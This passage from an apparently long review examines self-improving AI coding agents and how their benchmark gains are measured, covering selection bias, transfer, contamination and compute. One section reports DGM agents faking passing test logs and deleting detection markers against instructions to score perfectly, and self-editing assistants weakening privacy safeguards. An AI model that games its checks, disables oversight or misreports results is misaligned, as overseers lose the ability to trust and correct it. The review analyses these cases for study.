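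The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Zhang's team compared the methods over the same number of rounds but did not match their compute, and an evolved meta agent can make more model calls in each round. The starting grader scored 0.0 because of its output format, as happened in paper review. A program that always gave the most common of the four marks would score at least 0.25, but in four of five runs the original meta agent gained 0.01 or less in 50 rounds. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between a meta agent that studies the test results and one that edits without looking at them.

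Outside researchers tested the Hyperagents method starting from more capable agents and found smaller gains. Wang and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 on 97 banking tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 coding tasks, using two established scaffolds for each. The average success rate rose by 5.2 and 6.6 percentage points on the banking tasks and by 1.8 and 2.7 points on the coding tasks. AHE, a method that edits the scaffold using condensed records of past attempts, gained 5.4 and 5.9 points on banking and 4.4 and 2.1 on coding. The editable improver therefore had no clear advantage over AHE, though differences of a few points could be due to chance.

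### Whether the gains compound

If a better meta agent can produce a still better one, a head start should grow over time. *Hyperagents* tested this by unfreezing the meta agents and running DGM-H on olympiad grading for 200 rounds. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that began with the crude first hyperagent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The runs with transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but the others had nearly caught up by the end.

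The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with a frozen meta agent. In separate runs that had four times as many rounds and could also rewrite the meta agent, the median was only 0.01 higher. The test may have left little room for improvement, since ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, scored 0.670. When the researchers started with ProofAutoGrader as the task agent and used a transferred meta agent to improve it, the best score was 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. These results show that the method can improve a strong existing program, but not that each improvement makes the next one larger.

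*Hyperagents* presents self-accelerating progress as a possibility and does not claim to have demonstrated it. Doing so would require a series of swap tests. Chen and colleagues argue that a claim of compounding needs repeated tests in which the improver's gains grow over a stated period, with the total cost reported. One could save the meta agent every 50 rounds, give each saved version the same starting task agent and the same computing budget, and plot its imp@k. Three invented results show what to look for:

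| Pattern | Round 0 | Round 50 | Round 100 | Round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Steady | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Accelerating | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The meta agent improves in all three rows, but its gains grow only in the last, from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.12. The transfer experiment compares only an early meta agent with a later one, so it can show that the meta agent improved but not whether its gains grew over time.

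On a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, scores would eventually level off even if the agent's improvement were accelerating. Researchers could avoid that ceiling by measuring how much computation each saved meta agent needs to bring the same starting agent to a fixed score. If improvement were accelerating, each meta agent would reduce that amount by a larger factor than the one before. Task scores in *Hyperagents* plateau within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang's team suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

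## How changes are tested, and how the tests mislead

In most of the systems described so far, an edit counts as an improvement if the edited agent scores higher on a few dozen benchmark tasks. But a higher score can also come from luck, a close fit to those tasks, faults in the benchmark, or the agent interfering with its own test.

### Choosing the luckiest agent

Suppose a search produces 80 agents that are all equally good, each with a 50 per cent chance of solving any task. The search tests each one on 60 tasks. If the outcomes are independent, like coin flips, the standard error of one agent's score is

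√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points. The highest of 80 such scores will on average lie about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, which is 16 points too high. A researcher who compared the first agent with the best one would typically report a rise from 50 to 66 per cent, although the search had improved nothing.

The real figure is smaller because all the agents face the same tasks. Tasks that are easy enough for every agent to solve, or too hard for any of them, create no chance differences between their scores. Suppose every agent solves 24 of the 60 tasks, no agent solves another 24, and each agent has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 12. The true rate is still 50 per cent, but the standard error falls to 2.9 points, and the best of the 80 scores will be about 7 points too high. In a real search, the agents also differ in ability, so part of the winner's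 lead is real. Running the same agent several times on the same tasks would show how many of them it solves only some of the time.

The usual fix is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. In the example, it would score about 50 per cent on average, so the apparent gain would vanish. The new score can still be too high or too low by chance, but it isn't biased upwards. The bias returns if researchers test several finalists on the new tasks and report the best score. Retesting also comes too late to guide the search, which may have rewritten a lucky agent for many rounds and left a better one unused in the archive.

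The DGM tests its leading versions on 140 extra SWE-bench tasks. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it, because the final score on all 200 tasks still includes the 60 that helped a version qualify. If luck raised the score on those 60 by 16 points, it would still raise the final score by almost 5.

In the DGM's Polyglot results, the best agent solved 19 of the 50 exercises that guided the search and 69 of the full 225. If it solved the same 19 both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 29 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the starting agent. So it gained about 14 percentage points on new exercises, a little over half of the 24 it gained on the exercises that guided the search.

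### Whether gains carry over to other benchmarks

Fresh tasks from the same benchmark can't show whether an improvement helps with a different kind of work. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the best agent from the DGM's search on SWE-bench Verified and ran it on Polyglot. It solved 28.9 per cent of the exercises, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The agent that the DGM had evolved on Polyglot solved only four more exercises.

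The gain in the other direction was smaller. The agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against a starting score of 20.0, a difference of nine tasks in 200 that could be luck. In a third test, the search used only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did somewhat worse in the other languages than an agent evolved on all the languages, but much better than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements reflect general skill.

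Ren and colleagues, whose work on self-improvement without evaluation appeared in the first section, got a different result when they ran the DGM on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that guided the search | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| Score on that benchmark | 20.0% to 50.0% | 60.0% to 86.7% |
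| Transfer to Verified | not applicable | 64.0% to 63.3% |
| Transfer to Polyglot | 14.2% to 28.9% | 64.0% to 62.7% |
| Tasks in each transfer test | 225 | 50 |
| Model in the transfer tests | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Searches behind the figures | 1 | 3 |

The losses on Verified and Polyglot amount to less than one task in 50, so they are best read as no change. Ren and colleagues also ran one DGM search with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Its scores rose by 16.7 points on Pro and 6.0 on Verified, but did not rise on Polyglot.

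The starting agents had nearly the same two tools but very different models. With those tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64 per cent of the Polyglot sample, while o3-mini solved 14 per cent of the full benchmark. A stronger model can often work around an editor that only replaces whole files, for example by making small changes through the shell, so it probably gains less from a better editor. There was still room for improvement, because another method raised the same starting agent's score on Verified by 9.3 points.

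The searches also differed in length and material. Zhang and colleagues created 80 new versions, while Ren and colleagues created about 25, judging by the speed and duration they report. Ren and colleagues' Pro sample came from 11 projects, with a quarter of the tasks from a single email program. Their Verified sample was half Django and half Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. There is no particular reason to expect an edit that helps with the Pro projects to help with the Verified ones. The two experiments show that the DGM's improvements can transfer, but that a large gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee any gain elsewhere.

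### Merging edits without looking at scores

The method that did better on Verified is Ren and colleagues' own. It is called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate, and no benchmark score influences which edits it keeps. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a weakness, a mechanism to fix it and the conditions for calling the job done.
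2. The agent implements each proposal in a separate copy of its code. All seven copies start from the same version.
3. Ordinary scripts discard any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files outside the permitted area.
4. The model looks for edits that work together, duplicate each other or conflict. It reads the most promising ones in full, usually from one to three copies, and writes their useful parts afresh into the original agent.
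5. Stricter scripts run the merged agent through a few prepared scenarios. They check, for instance, that every tool call gets a reply and that the agent eventually stops. If it fails, the old agent stays in place.

One merger combined two copies' changes to the shell tool. One copy had made the tool report a command's exit status, the number that shows whether the command failed, and the other had made it read long output continuously. Ren and colleagues tested both copies and the merged agent on a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with status 7. The first copy timed out, the second returned every line but no status, and the merged agent returned every line and the status.

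Merging can also remove a fault. In a run with Qwen, one copy's editor used the nearest match when it couldn't find the exact text. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, it changed `timeout_ms`. The merged version accepted an inexact match only if the difference was in trailing spaces.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten rounds and compared it with the DGM, HGM and several altered versions of ELITE, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

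| System | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the copy with the best Pro score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE, one proposal per round and no merging | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE without the validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

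The figures for DGM, HGM, ELITE and ELITE without checks are averages of three runs. The other two altered versions were run once each. With Qwen, ELITE again did slightly worse than DGM on Pro (45.6 against 50.0 per cent) and better on Polyglot (61.3 against 50.0). Its lead on Verified was under three points, and the DGM figure there comes from a single run.

ELITE never chose an agent by its score, so picking agents that scored well by chance cannot have inflated its 85.6 per cent on Pro. The DGM scored about the same on those 60 tasks, which suggests that most of its gain there wasn't due to chance either.

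Most of ELITE's improvement came early. In a DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues traced in detail, the first merged agent already scored 81.7 per cent on Pro. Four more accepted updates raised the score to 86.7, though it fell twice along the way. The starting agent apparently had a few obvious faults that a competent model could find by reading the code. It is less clear how far the method would get once those were fixed.

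Ren and colleagues suggest that repeated selection on the same tasks encourages improvements specific to that benchmark. The version of ELITE that kept the best-scoring copy fits this explanation, since it did better than full ELITE on Pro and worse on both other benchmarks. But the version with one proposal per round fits it badly, because it never used a Pro score and still gained 21.7 points on Pro and nothing on the others, just like the DGM. The starting agent's faults may have mattered more on Pro than on the other benchmarks. A single run can't settle this, but it shows that poor transfer is not by itself evidence of overfitting.

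Without the validity checks, ELITE ended up scoring 13 points lower on Verified and 19 points lower on Polyglot than the agent it started from. Like the DGM without its archive, it always builds on its latest accepted version, so damage accumulates. In the traced run, the first set of checks rejected seven of 48 copies, but six were false alarms. The second set rejected two of seven merged agents, one for putting tool messages in the wrong order and one for making too many calls. This hints that the second set accounts for most of the benefit, but Ren and colleagues removed both sets together, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. ELITE's evaluator consists of scripts that check whether an agent runs, together with the model's judgment about which edits are worth keeping.

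### Faults in the benchmarks

A benchmark can also mislead because its tasks are defective or its answers are already known. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data includes its problems or their solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but then audited it and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken.

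OpenAI has since withdrawn its endorsement of Pro, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The tasks come from real software projects, and some are too strict, too vague or misleading. A test might require a function name that isn't in the task description. The ranking organization Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes that comes with its code.

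These faults make the high scores on Pro hard to interpret. If 30 per cent of Ren and colleagues' 60 tasks were broken, an agent that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70 per cent, but the DGM averaged 86.7 per cent. The sample may contain fewer broken tasks than the whole benchmark, or the agents may have passed many of the broken ones. A model might pass a broken task by guessing what the test requires, remembering the original fix from training or finding it in the commit history, and its score would be the same in each case.

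Contamination distorts a comparison between two agents less than it distorts a single score. A starting agent and its descendants use the same weights, so any remembered solutions help them all. The DGM's rise from 20 to 50 per cent on Verified is therefore better evidence than the 50 per cent itself, which may overstate how well the agent would repair unfamiliar software. But the effects don't cancel exactly, because a scaffold that makes several attempts at each bug, as the DGM's later versions did, gives the model several chances to recall a fix it has seen. Zhang and colleagues considered SWE-bench likely to be in the training data and Polyglot less so, which makes the transfer to Polyglot more valuable evidence.

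Broken tasks can also misdirect a search. If two versions of an agent are equally good at sound tasks but one is better at guessing what a faulty test requires, the search will favour that version.

### Agents that interfere with their own tests

Copying a fix from the commit history is a form of reward hacking, because it raises the score without the repair work the score was meant to measure. Agents that rewrite their own code can also raise their score by changing something the test relies on.

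Sakana AI reports two kinds of misbehavior in the DGM. In the first, instead of running a project's tests, the agent wrote a log that looked like a test program's output and showed every test passing. The log then became part of the model's input for its next step, so the agent carried on as if its changes worked.

Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, but the term fits only loosely, because the benchmark has its own hidden tests and a false log can't make a patch pass them. The agent mainly misled itself, much as BabyAGI did when it invented temperatures.

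In the second, clearer case, the researchers tried to use the DGM to stop the agent from inventing tool results. They added markers to the agent's records of tool use, wrote a function that used the markers to detect invented results, and had the DGM optimize the resulting score. Many of the new versions invented fewer results. Others removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. One of these got a perfect score because the function could no longer detect invented results.

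The agent could remove the markers because they were in code it could edit. It could not change the program that scored the agents, but it could change the evidence that program relied on. The researchers found the sabotage by reading the code changes, which the archive preserves. That works for a few dozen versions of a small program, but it would be much harder with thousands of versions or with a program too complicated for people to follow. Zhang and colleagues mention the danger of such complexity in their discussion of safety.

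### Evaluators that evolve too

If agents eventually learn to satisfy any fixed test, one response is to keep improving the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves agents and their evaluators together. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

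The RQGM system is particularly useful for tasks that have no automatic test. No program can determine whether a research paper is good, but there are records of which papers reviewers accepted. Researchers can test an AI reviewer against those records, and the reviewer can then score an AI writer. RQGM divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer scores all the writers, while new reviewers compete on papers with known decisions. At the end of the epoch, the best new reviewer replaces the frozen one if it does better on those papers, but not if they tie.

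After a reviewer is replaced, the search deletes the scores that depended on it, because a pass means less from a lenient reviewer than from a strict one. The writers stay in the archive and get new scores when the search returns to them. Within each epoch, the search works much like HGM's.

RQGM also corrects for small samples. An agent with S successes and F failures is scored at the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is given the results so far. A reviewer that was right 5 times out of 5 scores 0.61, and one that was right 40 times out of 50 scores 0.69. The second ranks higher despite its lower success rate because there is more evidence for it. Iacob and colleagues also divide their data into three parts. The meta agent learns from one, the search chooses agents using another, and the final scores come from a third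 that the search never uses.

On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks, the agents that RQGM evolved got feedback from both the benchmark's own tests and an evolving code reviewer. The best agent passed 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both percentages would fit a held-out set of 56 tasks, in which case the lead is four tasks. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7 to 69.9 per cent. Neither difference is large enough to rule out luck.

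The results for papers and proofs depend heavily on which AI systems judge them. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by RQGM's best writer and 21.8 per cent of papers by the comparison system's. But one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the RQGM writer's papers and another 86 per cent, so the average is a poor measure of how good the papers are.

On olympiad proofs, RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed prover at 4.07. One of the three graders was RQGM's own. Without that grader, RQGM's prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08.

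RQGM used its changing evaluator to address a known bias towards AI-written papers. The comparison system's reviewer accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. When RQGM replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted about 30 per cent of both AI and human papers. It agreed with 80 per cent of the recorded decisions, but it was strict with human authors too, since half the papers in that dataset had been accepted. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

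A system that evolves its evaluator still needs a fixed standard. A program that the agents can't edit picks the winning reviewer by comparing reviewers against human decisions and other recorded results. Those records may contain errors and biases, which reviewers can learn to reproduce.

### Harm that the score leaves out

A change can raise the score without gaming the test and still do damage that nobody measured. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SEABench*, using personal assistants that edit their own standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. They first did ordinary tasks and received feedback on whether they had completed them, but not on safety. Then the researchers switched off self-editing and gave the assistants new tasks in which the habits they had learned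 might cause harm.

In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have hidden them by default. In others, an assistant combined records from different parts of the user's life for one task and made this a rule for all future tasks. Each edit helped with the task at hand. The edited assistants completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for unedited ones. However, they also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unedited assistants failed none.

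The zero results from the method. Das and colleagues began with tests that the unedited assistant had passed, then revised the wording up to five times, looking for versions that only the edited one would fail. This is useful for finding dangerous edits, as the researchers intended, but it can't show how common such edits are. As with the selection problem at the start of this section, choosing tests by their outcomes exaggerates the difference between the two assistants.

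The results for every version of every test are more informative. Across 3,435 attempts each, the edited assistants failed 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the unedited ones 833 times (24 per cent). Only the edited assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unedited one failed in 242. The 242 cases roughly indicate how often one assistant fails alone by chance. The difference between the two counts is substantial, but even this comparison includes wordings that the researchers' program generated to make the edited assistant fail.

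Edits to tools led to failures in 56 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 39 per cent for edits to instructions and 37 per cent for edits to memory. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning before an answer goes out, and tested it on 192 records from one model, Kimi K2.5. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about nine in ten harmful answers after edits to instructions and memory, but only 55 per cent after edits to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

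## What rewriting adds to a fixed model

An agent's score depends on its model, its scaffold and how much compute it uses on each task. To measure what rewriting adds, researchers have to change the scaffold while keeping the model, and ideally the compute, the same. Many experiments keep the model fixed, but few also keep compute fixed.

### One model in three arrangements

Suppose a model has to fix the invoicing program from the first section in three different setups, with the same weights each time. In a single call, the user pastes in the code that seems relevant, and the model returns a corrected version without running it. A scaffold written by engineers lets the model search the project, edit files and run tests. A scaffold rewritten by the agent lets the model do the same things, using tools and instructions that the agent developed in response to earlier failures.

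| | Single call | Scaffold written by people | Scaffold the agent rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists between tasks | Nothing | The code, and any memory the designers included | The code with the agent's edits, and any memory |
| What people can inspect | The prompt and the answer | The code, the prompts and a log of each step | The same, but including edits that no person planned |
| What people can undo | There is no lasting change to undo | Any update to the code | Any edit, if the system keeps earlier versions |
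| Running cost | One call per task | Many calls per task | Many calls per task, plus the cost of the search |
| Predictability | Answers vary, but the procedure is fixed | Steps vary, but the procedure changes only when engineers change it | The same once frozen, but lower while rewriting continues |

Once the search stops, a company can freeze, review and run the rewritten scaffold like any other program. The scaffold becomes less predictable only if the rewriting continues while people are using it. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents whose tools, skills and helper agents change in stages, and reports "harness-induced forgetting" as the scaffold expands. The researchers made those changes themselves, but an agent that keeps adding its own tools may have the same problem.

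### The same scaffold with other models

An evolved scaffold that helps only the model used during the search may just compensate for that model's quirks. To test this, Zhang and colleagues in 2025 ran the best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench search with two other models on the same 200 tasks.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
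| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor when both used the starting scaffold, but solved 19 more tasks when both used the evolved one. A comparison using only the starting scaffold would have missed the newer model's advantage.

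On Polyglot, the gains almost disappeared when the evolved scaffold was used with other models. The DGM had raised o3-mini's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but its scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Each of these gains amounts to about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count them as further evidence that the improvements transfer between models, but they are too small to distinguish from chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored slightly higher with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so switching models would have raised the score as much as the 80 rounds of search did.

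*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports a Polyglot score of 96.9 per cent for a scaffold that evolved with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then ran with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score under a simple scaffold, this impressive figure can't show how much the evolved scaffold added. Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. When run with Qwen, ELITE's scaffold from the DeepSeek run outperformed the DGM's and HGM's on all three benchmarks.

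### Whether the gains shrink

Most of these searches began with a deliberately crude scaffold, so some of their gains come from rediscovering what engineers already knew. With the same model, the best agents from the DGM and HGM roughly matched the best hand-built scaffolds. Weng and colleagues claim more for GEA. It scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 71.8 of the hand-built OpenHands, and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, far above the 52.0 of Aider, another hand-built agent. But GEA's final agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both hand-built agents used GPT-5, so the comparison is between models as well as scaffolds.

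Ren and colleagues ran a more demanding test with Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than any in the DGM experiments. They started from mini-swe-agent, the small but established scaffold that Live-SWE-agent also builds on, and used ELITE, which merges edits without using benchmark scores. Ten rounds produced six accepted versions. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the starting agent scored 71.7 per cent, the first accepted version 73.3, the third 80.0 and the sixth 83.3. The final agent also scored 78 per cent on both Verified and Polyglot, up from the starting agent's 70 and 72 respectively.

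Those gains amount to seven tasks out of 60, four out of 50 and three out of 50, all from a single run. Any one of them could be luck, but together they are more convincing because all three scores rose and ELITE had not used any of them to choose which edits to keep.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a cruder scaffold, ELITE had gained 25.6 points on Pro, more than twice as much. A similar decline appears across systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the final SWE-bench Verified scores of SICA, the DGM, HGM and MGM. The table below adds their starting scores and the ELITE run with Opus 5.5. The last column gives the net share of the starting agent's failures that the search eliminated.

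| System and model solving the tasks | Start | End | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 53.0% | 36.0 | 43% |
| DGM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
| HGM, GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 | 28% |
| MGM, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 | 32% |
| ELITE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.0% | 78.0% | 8.0 | 27% |

The gain in points falls steadily as the starting score rises, partly because there is less left to gain. The share of failures eliminated falls much less. The comparison is rough because the systems used different samples of tasks. The first four systems also chose their agents by scores on these tasks, which inflates their results. So the table is weak evidence that rewriting is becoming less useful, and it can't show whether better models or better starting scaffolds are responsible.

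A stronger model depends less on good tools, but it also writes better edits and uses new tools better, so it could gain either less or more from rewriting. When ELITE started from the same scaffold with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash began far ahead of Qwen-3.7-Plus on Pro and still gained about twice as much, but Qwen gained more on Polyglot. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run searches from good and bad scaffolds with one model, then repeat them with a stronger one.

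### Changing the model instead

Those two ELITE runs also allow a direct comparison between rewriting the scaffold and replacing the model. A user of Qwen-3.7-Plus could either evolve a better scaffold or keep the simple one and switch to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | Qwen, simple scaffold | Qwen, ELITE's scaffold | DeepSeek, simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.3% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
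| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Polyglot | 50.0% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

Switching gave higher scores on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on Polyglot. DeepSeek was also cheaper, at about $8 per ELITE run compared with $20 for Qwen.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran three models with a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3. All three models now have successors. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4 mini by about 16 points, more than ELITE added to Claude Opus 5.5 on any of its benchmarks.

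Switching to a new model often only requires the user to change a setting, because the developer has already paid for the training. But the new model may cost more per call, and someone who already uses the best available model has no better one to switch to. Rewriting and upgrading can also be combined, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result shows.

### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

Some of the DGM's improvements, such as making several attempts at each task, simply use more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones.

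Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal without any other improvement. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the chance of at least one success is 0.49, almost the same as the 50 per cent the DGM reached from a start of 20 per cent. The real benefit of extra attempts is smaller, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly and something has to pick out the successful attempt. Many of the DGM's other edits, such as viewing only part of a file, save computing. But the calculation shows why a fair test has to give the fixed scaffold the same number of attempts.

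ELITE's instructions tell the model not to combine several full passes through a task, so its gains are less likely to come from extra attempts. But one of its edits added a review after every solution. In one recorded task, the review removed three stray database files with 15,710 lines of text from a patch that then passed. Ren and colleagues did not score the patch before the review, so it might have passed without it.

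Wang and colleagues compared four ways of using five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For rewriting, they used AHE, the method from the hyperagents comparison that edits a scaffold using records of past attempts. The agents saw test results in only one of the two settings, and in that setting a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages over the three models.

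| Use of the budget | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for reference | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for the whole benchmark | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting one scaffold for the whole benchmark came last of the four methods in both settings. When it had test results, its average success on a single attempt, a better measure of the scaffold itself, rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent, so most of the improvement to 79.0 per cent came from having five attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewriting does worse than repeated attempts, but it fell behind five separate attempts mostly because of its results with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, it was slightly ahead, at 89.3 per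 cent to 87.1. It is safer to conclude that rewriting added little or nothing beyond the extra attempts.

One objection is that the comparison ignores reuse. Repeated attempts cost money on every task, but a better scaffold is paid for once and can help with thousands of later tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues also evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after, so they found no sign of a reusable improvement. With so few test tasks, however, they could have missed a gain of a few points, and five rounds is a short search compared with the DGM's 80.

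They suggest two explanations. The remaining failures on Terminal-Bench may come from the model's limits rather than the scaffold's, and a command line with a basic prompt may already be enough for most tasks the model can solve.

*EvoMAS* (2026), which evolves systems of several agents, reports a different result on SWE-bench Verified. In one comparison, the hand-built SWE-agent solved 33.6 per cent of the tasks on its own and 37.8 per cent when a model chose among ten attempts, which used 40 million tokens. EvoMAS solved 42.7 per cent with 29 million. The paper also reports a 7.7-point lead with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a matched budget. A better arrangement of agents can therefore beat repeated attempts, although the agents in EvoMAS do not necessarily rewrite their own code.

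Feedback from earlier attempts may explain part of such a lead. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used GPT-5 to find better methods for training a small language model, and ideas that built on earlier results did better than the same number of independent ideas. But an agent can also use feedback without changing its scaffold, by making five attempts that each build on the last.

### Where rewriting beat repeated attempts

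Wang and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewriting in long games. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. Agents score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. Each agent had 2,000 actions and started with VISTA, a well-engineered scaffold, with its memory-updating features switched off.

| What the agent could change during the game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
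|---|---|---|
| Only its solution | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and other parts of the scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

For example, the agents wrote tools to compare successive images or mark routes. Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. Opus's score on another game fell from 18.5 to 3.6, but the average gains were large for both models.

On five long strategy and simulation games from EdgeBench, the agents started with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. After 12 hours per game, rewriting had raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with rewriting on two of the games.

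In both experiments, the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time. The gains resemble those of Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools for the bug it is fixing, more than those of the DGM, whose changes are meant for any project. The experiments show that an agent can learn useful things about an unfamiliar environment and build them into its tools, but they don't show that those tools would help in another game.

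The model still mattered at least as much as the rewriting. Terra with a fully editable scaffold scored lower than Opus 4.8 with a fixed one. Wang and colleagues also cite a perfect score on the same 25 games for Claude Opus 5 with VISTA's memory features, well above Opus 4.8's score with a fully editable scaffold.

### What a search costs and when it pays

The original DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or nearly $6 per task. Ren and colleagues' runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash were far cheaper:

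| Search | Tests on benchmark tasks | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 810 | 2,900 million | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 800 | 2,100 million | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 80 million | 5 hours | $8 |

The token counts are estimates, and the times depend on how many jobs each system ran in parallel. The budgets also differed, so the table shows the resources these particular runs used but doesn't show which method is most efficient.

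Whether a search pays for itself depends on how many tasks the agent will do afterwards. If the search costs C, raises the success rate by g, and adds e to the cost of each task, and if each extra solved task is worth v, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

n = C / (gv − e).

Suppose a correct fix is worth $50 and the evolved agent costs no more to run. The original DGM gained 30 percentage points, so it would break even after 22,000 / (0.30 × 50), or about 1,470 tasks. If the evolved agent cost twice as much to run, adding nearly $6 per task, it would break even after about 2,400 tasks.

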